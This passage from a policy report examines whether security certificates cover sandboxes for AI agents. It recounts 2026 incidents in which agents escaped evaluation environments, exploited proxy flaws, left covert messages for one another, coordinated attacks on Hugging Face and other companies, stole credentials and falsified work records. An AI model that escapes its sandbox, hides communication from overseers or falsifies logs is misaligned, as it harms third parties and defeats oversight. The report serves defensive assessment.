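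Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. Agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. Agents also used someone's account at an unnamed storage service and a container that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company that sells sandboxes.

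Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

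Irregular had also tested models for Google and Meta. In May Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, guessing a password in one case and using login details from public records in the other two, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Irregular said that the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape", The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports. That may well be accurate, since nobody had blocked the model's way out of the test environment, but it made little difference to the company that was hacked.

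The Google and Meta cases can only be classified roughly. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes Google's case to a misconfiguration by the testing partner, and Meta gave the same explanation for its own. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) relays a report that Meta's model also changed the victim's internal systems, which Meta's statement neither confirmed nor denied. METR evaluates AI models and employs two of the three researchers who went to OpenAI. It wants independent inquiries to establish which safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Statements to the press don't establish either point for Google or Meta.

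### Did any certificate apply?

None of this shows that a certificate failed, because both environments were probably outside the scope of the companies' product certificates. Neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's account mentions an audit report or certificate for the environment concerned. OpenAI's FedRAMP certification covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's API, and OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data or its products. Anthropic states that its evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data.

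It is arguable whether a certificate should have covered OpenAI's research environment. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its security tools. If OpenAI's products used the same store, a break-in at the research environment could affect customers, and an assessor ought to include that environment. An ordinary certificate would more naturally have covered the production systems at Hugging Face, the victim.

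The table is therefore hypothetical. It covers whether a control would have applied if an assessor had examined each environment, and whether the assessor would have found the problem.

| Kind of failure | Clearest case | Closest existing control | Would an assessor have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a boundary component | OpenAI's package service | Penetration testing under FedRAMP | Only if testers attacked that service |
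| Wrong configuration | Open internet access at Irregular | Deny by default, in FedRAMP Classes C and D | Probably, by trying a connection from inside |
| Permitted channel put to an unintended use | Messages that agents left in the package service | Preventing exfiltration, in FedRAMP Class D | Unlikely, because OpenAI had approved the channel |
| Reachable credentials | A shared key, and strangers' exposed passwords | Access limits and rotation of keys | The shared key perhaps, the passwords no |
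| Several agents acting together | About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents | None that clearly applies | No |

One incident can involve several kinds of failure. In OpenAI's summary of its own incident, agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other companies' systems.

### Flaws and wrong settings

OpenAI's network design resembled what FedRAMP's controls on outbound traffic require, with a managed package service in place of a direct connection. An assessor could have approved it. The weakness was in the service's code, where agents found at least four previously unknown flaws between 26 June and 13 July. A rule about patching quickly can't help with a flaw that nobody knows about. A laboratory that evaluated the containers would have left out the package service because it was a separate product. Penetration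 testers might have found one of the flaws if their instructions had covered every service a sandbox could reach.

OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, blocked the route that agents had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The package service was in effect an egress proxy, so replacing it would have ended the guarantee under the specimen claim.

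On 19 July agents took control of a host through another of the flaws, a publicly known weakness in its Linux kernel. An auditor who samples patches could notice a missing one, but OpenAI describes the weakness as recent, so the host might still have been within a normal patching deadline, such as Corral's 14 days.

The fault at Irregular would have been much easier to find. A program inside the sandbox only had to try an outside address, which is the kind of configuration check described in the previous section. Watching how agents behaved would have been a poor substitute. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. If new runs went wrong at the same rate, the chance of seeing even one break-in in 3,000 of them would be:

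1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^3,000 ≈ 0.12

The rate was presumably higher in the faulty environment, since the review also covered others. Even so, a connection test would have found the open exit on the first attempt, months before anyone read the transcripts.

An assessor should test a platform's settings against the promise made to the customer, because the provider's own records may differ from it. Anthropic describes the cause both as a misconfiguration and as a misunderstanding between the two companies. If Irregular's records listed internet access as approved, the settings would have passed a check against those records and failed only a check against what Anthropic believed it was getting. A source told Gold that some test environments have limited internet access on purpose, which makes such a misunderstanding plausible.

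The same fault affected three developers because they shared a supplier, Irregular. If each developer had an audit report that carved out Irregular, all three reports could have been clean.

### Permitted channels and reachable keys

In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in the package service. They used credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. An assessor who compared the network's connections with an approved list would have found this connection on the list. FedRAMP's control on exfiltration comes closest to covering such misuse, but the messages never left OpenAI's network, so they might not have counted as exfiltration.

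A stricter rule might let agents download packages but not write anything. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI restricted the requests agents could send to the service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. SC-31 is meant to find hidden channels like this, but FedRAMP leaves it out of every class.

Most of the cases involved credentials. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one key to the package service, and OpenAI removed that key from new workloads in early July. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens that were valid for a year, whereas clause 4 of the specimen claim sets a limit of one hour. An auditor would probably look at arrangements like these, because SOC 2 and FedRAMP both cover who can hold keys.

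Most of the credentials that agents used to reach other companies belonged to people unconnected with OpenAI or Google. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, and Gemini entered two companies' systems with login details that were already public. An audit of OpenAI or Google would not cover passwords that other people had exposed. Once an agent can reach the whole internet, clause 4 becomes nearly impossible to meet, however well the platform manages its own secrets.

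### Agents working together

OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated from one another as well as from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Clause 1 protects another tenant's data, and all these agents belonged to one tenant, so the messages alone would not have broken it. FedRAMP's control SC-4 stops data passing between "users" through shared storage. An assessor could count each agent as a user, but would more naturally take the word to mean people or customers.

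Cooperation also makes test results less reliable, because a penetration test with a single attacker would not reproduce it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

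The bound on breach rates in the previous section assumes that trials are independent, but these agents did not act independently. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents quickly joined it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions of its commercial products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, but one agent was enough to post working credentials for all the others.

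Public accounts conflict on whether agents also falsified the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications, in which the command shown differed from the command that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may describe different records. To check the promise in clause 7 that the workload cannot alter the log, an assessor would have to find out which records come from inside the sandbox and try to falsify them from there.

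### What the schemes take for granted

The schemes treat a tenant as an accountable customer that knows what its workload does. This assumption can fail, as it did at Modal. Modal's technology chief said that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's agent used the endpoint as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal said that its isolation was not compromised, and OpenAI reported the same. An audit of the barrier between Modal's tenants could therefore have been entirely correct, but it would not have shown who was using the sandbox.

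OpenAI, which was responsible for the agents, didn't know what they were doing either. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its agents three days later.

A second assumption is that the people who need protection are customers. SOC 2 covers a company's promises to its customers, FedRAMP covers federal data and PCI DSS covers payment card data. Hugging Face was OpenAI's supplier, so it would have had no reason to ask for an audit report on OpenAI's sandboxes. ISO/IEC 27001 allows a company to list harm to strangers among its risks, but sets no minimum level of protection for those people.

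Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them about an incident. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, when it was still trying to reach the third. Google thought it had no need to announce its case, which became public through a newspaper in September. And outsiders do much of the work of responding. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It had to run an open-weight model on its own machines because the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the attack data.

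Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that also escaped the lab. Prosecution might give developers a reason to be careful, but it would come after the harm. A certificate that covered harm to outsiders could require evidence beforehand.

The schemes also focus more on who has access than on what an agent does with it. An auditor can confirm that someone approved the overnight agent's access to the code-hosting site, but not that the agent will push to the right repository. In one of Anthropic's cases, the harmful step was publishing a package on a public registry, which anyone can do.

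Finally, no scheme described so far sets a deadline for stopping a workload. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows what can happen in the meantime:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from the cloud store |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a host |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
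| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation |

The response took five hours and 34 minutes. Clause 6 lets the tenant stop a workload within 60 seconds of giving the order, but most of the delay at OpenAI came before anyone gave it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff investigated an alert, traced it to the evaluation and decided that they did not need to stop it, so a faster switch would have made no difference that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals.

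A useful requirement would set one time limit for deciding whether an alert is real and another for stopping the work. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could test such a rule by raising false alarms at night and timing the response. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a one-hour limit could have prevented a lot of the damage.

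### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Coder's chief executive thinks the attack on Hugging Face would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He argues in TechRadar that many sandboxes are easy to escape because they are badly built, and he calls the idea of an AI breakout a red herring. Irregular's cases and OpenAI's repairs both support his view. A closed network would have prevented all of Irregular's cases. OpenAI moved its research workloads into microVMs, blocked all their outbound access at first, and removed the package service from that environment.

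But he describes the proxy that failed as a service running inside the sandbox, and recommends enforcing the boundary at a lower level. OpenAI describes a service outside the sandboxes that many of them shared. Even if enforced correctly, a kernel rule that permitted connections to this service would still have let agents exploit the service's flaws. A stronger compute barrier would not have prevented this either. One agent gained control of the virtual machine around its container, but OpenAI's network rules then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, and it got out through the package service instead.

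Removing the package service closed off the agents' way out, but it also stopped whatever work they needed the service for. The overnight agent cannot upgrade a library without downloading packages. Even a properly built sandbox needs some way out for work like that, and someone has to secure it. In case a sandbox fails, Coder's chief executive wants automatic kill switches in the infrastructure first, safety officers at each laboratory second, and a regulator that mainly audits both.

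Octopus Deploy, which makes tools for releasing software, took a different view in an article written before the July incident. It argued that a developer's personal agent benefits from a sandbox because it can access almost anything, but that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for a shared agent that a company builds for one narrow task. It reasoned that a shared agent acts only through a few tools, which are typical web services that companies already know how to secure.

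This is mostly right for an agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds. The 2026 cases do not refute it directly, since those agents could run any code they liked, but they cast doubt on the assurance that ordinary practice will secure the tools. OpenAI's package service was a standard commercial product, and the part of Hugging Face that agents entered was a service for processing datasets. Octopus Deploy would trust existing practices to protect conventional software of this kind. A hosted coding agent also falls between Octopus Deploy's two categories, because the platform offers it as a shared service but it has nearly the freedom of a personal agent.

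Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes an open-source product, in developer preview, that combines a sandbox with rules about its use. Marc Brooker of AWS, one of the engineers who introduced Firecracker, helped present the design. The reporter writes that isolation does not address how an agent uses a tool it already has. In Brooker's account, isolation has the important job of guaranteeing that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

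In this design, commands, tool calls and network requests pass through checkpoints that consult a shared history. A rule can block outbound web requests after the agent has read customer data, or allow a push only after the tests have passed. Such rules therefore govern the channels an agent is permitted to use. They might have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their first messages in the package service, but the agents recovered quickly from the restrictions of early July, which suggests that the rules would need to be very strict. The history also appears to cover one sandbox at a time, so it might not reveal activity spread thinly across 1,200 agents. Brooker concedes that the extra code could contain bugs that let an agent bypass the policy, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI's package service.

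The cases therefore support Coder's chief executive when an agent can work without network access. When an agent needs a connection, Brooker's approach provides protection that no microVM can. For the overnight job, that could mean a rule that allows pushes only to the company's own repository. Someone would have to write that rule for each customer, and a certificate that covered only the microVM would not show whether anyone had.

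## Do the new standards for AI and agents fill the gaps?

The new standards fill some of the gaps by covering prompt injection, tool use and agents' credentials, which SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 mostly leave to each company. They do much less about the barrier that isolates a workload. AIUC-1, a private certification for agents, mentions sandboxes and virtual machines but makes both optional. As of December 2026, the US government had not published its planned security controls for agents. Buyers can ask whether each standard requires isolation, whether it specifies how strong the isolation must be or how to test it, and whether anyone independent checks.

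### Standards for AI in general

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. It requires a company to identify the risks of its AI systems, choose controls and review them regularly, and a certification body can audit this process. The audit is independent, but it covers how the company manages risk, not the strength of any sandbox.

The standard improves on SOC 2 in one respect, by requiring companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, not only customers. If Corral, the invented sandbox provider, sought a certificate, it might have to consider what a runaway agent could do to strangers. But, as with ISO/IEC 27001, it could accept the remaining risk without strengthening or testing its barrier. Corral might also argue that its sandboxes are not AI systems, because they only run other companies' agents.

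Newer schemes assess products. The British Standards Institution, which already certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, added three assessments in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests finished applications built on language models for properties such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity. Another examines how a developer manages the risks of a particular AI product. An agent could do well in both even if no one had tried to break out of its sandbox.

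The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix extends its Cloud Controls Matrix, which calls for providers to separate tenants "appropriately". The guidance for version 1.1 differs by type of company. The *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* include deployment infrastructure in the scope of a provider's audit policy, so an auditor who followed them should at least look at the machines that run the workloads. The *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommend an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. They also recommend that assessors be independent "from the teams responsible for system development and operations", a condition that a company's internal auditors could meet.

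The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI scheme, which uses its AI Controls Matrix, starts with a self-assessment, as the ordinary STAR programme does. Buyers should therefore check the level of a registry entry before treating it as an independent assessment. A draft version of STAR for agents is an unofficial proposal, so providers cannot be certified under it yet.

EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life. It requires developers to keep separate environments for developing and tuning models, and to enforce the separation with technical controls. This protects the model and its training data, but it does not address one tenant's untrusted code running next to another tenant's, and developers decide how strong the separation should be. A company can also claim to follow the standard without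 hiring an outside assessor.

### What AIUC-1 expects of a sandbox

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is more relevant because it applies to particular agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the standard's 15 July 2026 release. The company submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

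Under each requirement, AIUC lists things that companies "should" do and things they "may" do. The "may" items appear to be optional. For example, human approval for sensitive actions is a "may", and AIUC describes it in the same submission as a supplemental control that a company can select. The table shows the requirements closest to the specimen claim.

| Requirement | What companies should do | What they may do |
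|---|---|---|
| A005 Prevent cross-customer data exposure | Isolate customers' data, for example by "strict logical and physical separation" | Use privacy-enhancing technologies |
| A008 Prevent leakage of credentials and secrets | Detect keys in users' inputs, keep them out of generated code and store them securely | Remove keys from logs and saved conversations |
| B006 Prevent unauthorized AI agent actions | Limit which services an agent can reach, and raise an alert when it exceeds its limits | Run its code in a sandbox |
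| B008 Protect AI system deployment environment | Authenticate callers and encrypt data in transit | Isolate the machines that host the model |
| D003 Restrict unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved functions, limit their rate and record each call | Require human approval |

B006 refers to sandboxes most explicitly. Its optional measures include "sandboxed execution environments with configurable filesystem, network, and credential restrictions". This is a good description of what an agent platform sells, but a company can be certified without this measure. The wording also sets no minimum for any of the restrictions, so a sandbox with configurable network restrictions could have them all switched off.

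B008 mentions "infrastructure-level isolation techniques based on risk level" and gives container namespaces, virtual machines and dedicated GPUs as examples. The company decides which technique its risk justifies. The examples also concern the machines that host models, but the overnight coding agent's code runs elsewhere.

A005 is stronger because isolating customers' data is a "should". But AIUC gives physical separation only as an example, so a company might rely on software checks in a shared database. A005 also concerns the certified company's own customers. If a certified firm sold a coding agent that ran on Corral, A005 would cover the separation between that firm's clients, but it might not cover the separation between the firm and Corral's other tenants.

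AIUC-1 also does not clearly require the firm to investigate Corral. Requirement E006, on checking suppliers, refers to "foundation and upstream model providers" and does not mention companies that rent out sandboxes. An assessor would still have grounds to ask about Corral, since AIUC's proposed definition of an agentic system includes the environment where the agent is deployed.

### What AIUC-1 tests

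AIUC-1 has a stricter testing schedule than most of the older schemes. Outside experts must test several kinds of behaviour at least every three months, including harmful outputs, invented facts and tool calls. It separately requires quarterly adversarial testing that covers prompt injection and simulated malicious use of tools.

AIUC's own tests are part of the certification. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits companies against the standard, says they include thousands of adversarial prompts. Tecnoandroid's *AIUC-1* reports about 5,000 tests, mainly for false information, data leaks and attempts to override an agent's restrictions. AI systems help run and analyse the tests, and people make the final judgement.

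A penetration test of a microVM would miss the weakness that let an attacker steal files through Claude Cowork. The attacker put instructions in a document and used a permitted connection, so never breached the virtual machine. A test that gives an agent malicious documents and tools for sending files could reveal this weakness before an attacker finds it.

The results are much less useful as evidence about the barrier. If an agent passed all 5,000 tests, and they were independent trials of one kind of failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be:

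1 − 0.05^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.06 per cent

The tests cover several kinds of failure, so the bound for any one kind would be higher. More importantly, a test in which the agent refuses to attack its sandbox does not show what would happen if it tried. The result also would not apply to malicious code in a package the agent downloaded, because that code would run without the model's approval.

AIUC-1 also includes simulated attacks on "AI endpoints", the addresses through which outsiders send requests to the system. Like the yearly test of Corral's website, these attacks come from outside. D004 provides the clearest basis for an attack from inside. It requires outside assessors to test whether tool calls can reach restricted information or carry out unauthorised actions. Running code is a tool call for a coding agent, so an assessor could reasonably use the tool to attack the sandbox, but another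 could stop after checking that the agent asks permission before it deletes a file.

The failures of 2026 expose further limits. Requirement F001 covers guardrails against the use of AI for cyberattacks, but companies may "implement or document" them. Its title also refers to misuse, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. E001 requires a plan for security breaches and lists notices to customers, regulators and suppliers as examples. Such a plan would have covered Hugging Face, which supplied services to OpenAI, but it might not cover a stranger whose password an agent had guessed.

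AIUC's advice to regulators on stopping an agent is stricter than its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC recommends that staff should be able to pause a system and that someone should test whether this works. In AIUC-1, the requirement for ways to intervene, C009, is optional and has no time limit. AIUC also recommends testing interactions between agents, which AIUC-1 does not specifically mention in its quarterly tests.

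### Who checks

Outside auditors examine a company's controls. According to Sensiba, this includes reviewing production code, settings and logs, which are more direct evidence than a policy document. AIUC then runs its technical tests, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate.

AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the auditors. Sensiba became fully accredited in November 2026 after AIUC observed it auditing Cresta, whose agents handle customer service. The auditors are independent of the company that wants a certificate, but they need AIUC's permission to do this work. In the EU's Common Criteria scheme, by contrast, public authorities set the rules, and the laboratory that tests a product does not write the standard.

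AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If its tests missed a weakness, every certified agent could have it. The tests may miss weaknesses in the sandbox, since AIUC does not require an attack on it.

AIUC-1 is about to reach many more companies. In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, which writes the rules for SOC 2, announced a joint offering. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews.

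SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour, so it makes sense to combine them. But neither requires anyone to attack the barrier between tenants. A platform could hold both and still have no test results for clauses 1 and 2 of the specimen claim.

### What the United States has published

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on standards for agents. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open protocols for agents, and funding research on agent identity and security. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines. None of the aims specifically concerns the environment where an agent's code runs.

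NIST's work on control overlays could affect isolation more directly. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue, from which FedRAMP takes its controls, to one kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and guidance, so an overlay for agents could fill in the blanks that FedRAMP leaves to providers. In SC-7(21), on isolating components, it could list each tenant's sandbox as a component to isolate, so that Corral could no longer choose its billing database instead. It could also add SC-31, on covert channels.

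None of this has happened yet. The table shows how far the work had got by early December 2026.

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Request for information on the security of agents | Comments closed on 9 March 2026 |
| Concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation | Comments closed on 2 April 2026 |
| Overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that classify or forecast | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
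| Overlays for generative AI and for AI developers | Proposed |
| Overlays for single agents and for groups of agents | Proposed |

The concept paper comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Giving every agent its own identity might have helped OpenAI work out sooner which of its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. It would not have contained them, because an agent with a valid identity can still exploit a flaw in a proxy.

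NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists five volumes, the last of which covers agents. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but in early December its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only the outline for predictive AI. This is the same project under a new name. NIST renamed it in October because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

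The overlay for groups of agents would be especially valuable, because no existing control clearly applies to hundreds of agents working together. But NIST says the overlays will protect "information and users", and a company attacked by someone else's agent may not be a user of the system. Whether the overlays protect such a company will depend on their final wording. FedRAMP would also have to adopt the overlays before they could affect its certificates.

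### What the cyber agencies advise

Government cyber agencies moved faster, and on 1 May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance. The guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), covers both attacks on agents and risks from agents' own behaviour. This is broader than most older schemes, which treat the workload only as something to protect.

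The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage that Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes. It also recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

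Summaries differ on how strictly the advice limits the use of agents. PAI Platform reports that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk tasks. Under the first reading, the company with the overnight coding agent should never give an agent its most valuable source code, while under the second it could do so once the agent and its sandbox had proved reliable on less important projects.

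The UK's National Cyber Security Centre added interim guidance in August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions that nobody had authorised. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* lists its main controls, and four of them correspond closely to the specimen claim:

- Clause 3, on destinations: agents have no network access by default.
- Clause 4, on credentials: agents get only short-lived credentials, with the permissions their task needs.
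- Clause 6, on stopping a workload: someone can halt an agent immediately.
- Clause 7, on logs: nobody can tamper with the record of an agent's activity.

E2B and Vercel leave outbound access open by default, so a customer who followed this advice would have to change the settings before running an agent. The controls that Biometric Update lists do not cover a neighbouring tenant, an escape to the host or the platform's own staff, which clauses 1, 2 and 5 address. The guidance is also advice for organisations to apply themselves, and a platform that follows it receives no certificate.

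The same article describes a more promising way of checking. NCC Group, the consultancy that reviewed AWS's Nitro System, used a method from the National Cyber Security Centre to assess a product from the British company FIOR against 72 security claims. The product is a gateway that checks an agent's permissions before the agent acts. The assessment covers only version 26.2, and the published report identifies no unmet claims and one area of doubt. FIOR says the process took less than six months.

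This is close to the form an isolation claim needs, with separate claims, a named version and an outside assessor who can record doubt. Corral could have the seven clauses of the specimen claim assessed the same way. Buyers would still have to find out how the assessors checked each one. NCC Group's review of Nitro relied on interviews and documents, and a similar review of Corral would be weak evidence that a hostile workload could not escape.

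### Why RAND's security levels do not transfer

None of these standards grades a barrier by the attacker it can withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, does something similar for a different problem. It proposes five security levels for companies that develop advanced AI. Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. A comparable scale for sandboxes would be convenient, because Corral could then advertise one at "level 3".

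The levels describe how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The attacker is usually an outsider or a disloyal employee. On an agent platform, any customer can start inside, with administrator rights in a sandbox and permission to run any code. A company could protect its weights well and still have a weak barrier between its customers' sandboxes.

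The things to be stolen also differ in size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. If a company limited outbound traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief would need:

1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A limit on traffic provides real protection for model weights, because copying them out takes long enough for someone to notice. But at one megabyte per second, 50 megabytes of source code could be copied out in 50 seconds, and a stolen key in far less than one second. The same limit is therefore almost useless for protecting the overnight agent's secrets.

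Finally, RAND's levels were not designed to protect tenants or third parties from the company that implements them. A developer that protects its own weights has a strong incentive to make its defences work. But clause 5 of the specimen claim treats the platform's operator as a possible attacker, and an agent can also harm people who have no relationship with the operator.

The scale of attackers could still be useful, because the specimen claim defines the adversary's powers but not its skill or budget. Corral could add, for example, that its claim holds against a professional criminal group, and hire testers with comparable skills and time.

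### How specific should a standard be?

The main argument for keeping SOC 2 flexible is that a required mechanism soon goes out of date, and this applies equally to standards for agents. Agents also differ in what they can do, and one that can only look up orders may not need a microVM. Auditors need stable criteria to train staff and compare clients. In the summer of 2026, Sensiba had only provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 and needed a supervised audit before full accreditation.

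NVIDIA's advice shows how easily specific wording can exclude a workable product. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, and gives microVMs, Kata Containers and full virtual machines as examples. This sets a clearer minimum than AIUC-1 does and leaves some choice of product. But gVisor, which Anthropic uses to separate customers in its chat service, separates the kernels in software and does not need virtualisation. If a standard copied NVIDIA's wording, an assessor who read it strictly could reject gVisor.

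Because the wording is general, two very different platforms can both pass. Suppose two firms sell the same coding agent. One runs each session in a microVM, and the other runs sessions in containers that share a kernel. Both limit the agent to approved services, authenticate callers, encrypt traffic and keep logs, so both could meet the parts of B006 and B008 that AIUC-1 expects. The second firm could also select the optional control on isolation, because container namespaces are one of AIUC's examples. But a single flaw in the shared kernel could expose the data of all the second firm's customers. The two products would score differently for compute isolation under the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, but their certificates could look the same.

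The argument that standards cannot keep up is weaker for AIUC-1 than for ISO's documents. AIUC changed its requirements in the first quarter of 2026 and issued another release in July. It could require a separate kernel for agents that run unreviewed code, then revise the rule within months if a better form of isolation appeared. Certificates from different quarters would then be harder to compare, but printing the standard's version on each certificate would largely solve that.

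A required test, like the one in PCI DSS, would avoid most of the difficulty. AIUC-1 already has outsiders test tool calls every three months, and those testers could also attack the barrier between customers. Small firms might struggle to pay for this, and many could not arrange it without the platform's consent. It would be more practical for the platform to commission the test and share the results with every firm whose agents run there. Those firms could then use the results in their own certification until the platform changed its host software.

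## Who could issue or require a certificate of agent isolation?

Existing certifiers and laboratories could issue a certificate of agent isolation if they had a suitable standard, but none described so far combines an exact claim about the sandbox with a requirement that testers attack it from inside. The new AI laws are unlikely to fill this gap soon because they mostly regulate companies that train very large models. They do not require a company that only rents out sandboxes to prove that its barrier works. Customers, including governments, are in a better position to ask for proof.

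### How a certification scheme is built

Suppose Corral, the fictional sandbox provider, wants a certificate for clauses 1 and 2 of the specimen claim, which cover the protection of other tenants' data and the host. The table shows who would have to be involved, with ISO/IEC 27001 for comparison.

| Role | What it does | For ISO/IEC 27001 | For agent isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard owner | Writes and updates the requirements | ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC | Vacant, though NIST, ISO or AIUC could take it on |
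| Accreditation body | Checks that certifiers are competent and impartial | A national body, such as UKAS in the UK | The same national bodies |
| Certifier | Assesses the applicant, then issues, suspends or withdraws the certificate | A firm such as the British Standards Institution | A certifier that knows cloud services |
| Laboratory | Carries out any tests in the standard | Not needed | A penetration-testing firm or a Common Criteria laboratory |
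| Certified provider | Meets the requirements and reports changes | The company that wants the certificate | Corral |

Separate organisations usually fill these roles so that one can correct another. If a certifier approved Corral without looking at its hosts, the accreditation body could suspend the certifier. AIUC-1 lacks this safeguard, because AIUC fills three of the roles itself.

A scheme also needs a complaints procedure. If a customer found another tenant's file in its sandbox and Corral ignored the report, the customer could complain to the certifier, and then to the accreditation body if the certifier did nothing. Certifiers normally give a provider time to respond before they withdraw a certificate, which is fair to the provider, but an attacker could use the flaw in the meantime. A certificate of isolation would need a faster rule, such as automatic suspension once someone has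 demonstrated an escape, and a public register where buyers could see the suspension.

Corral could seek a certificate for its management system, its product or its service. A management-system certificate would cover only Corral's process for handling risks, and a product certificate would cover only one version of its virtual machine software. A service certificate would cover the platform as Corral runs it, including the egress proxy, the hosts and the staff.

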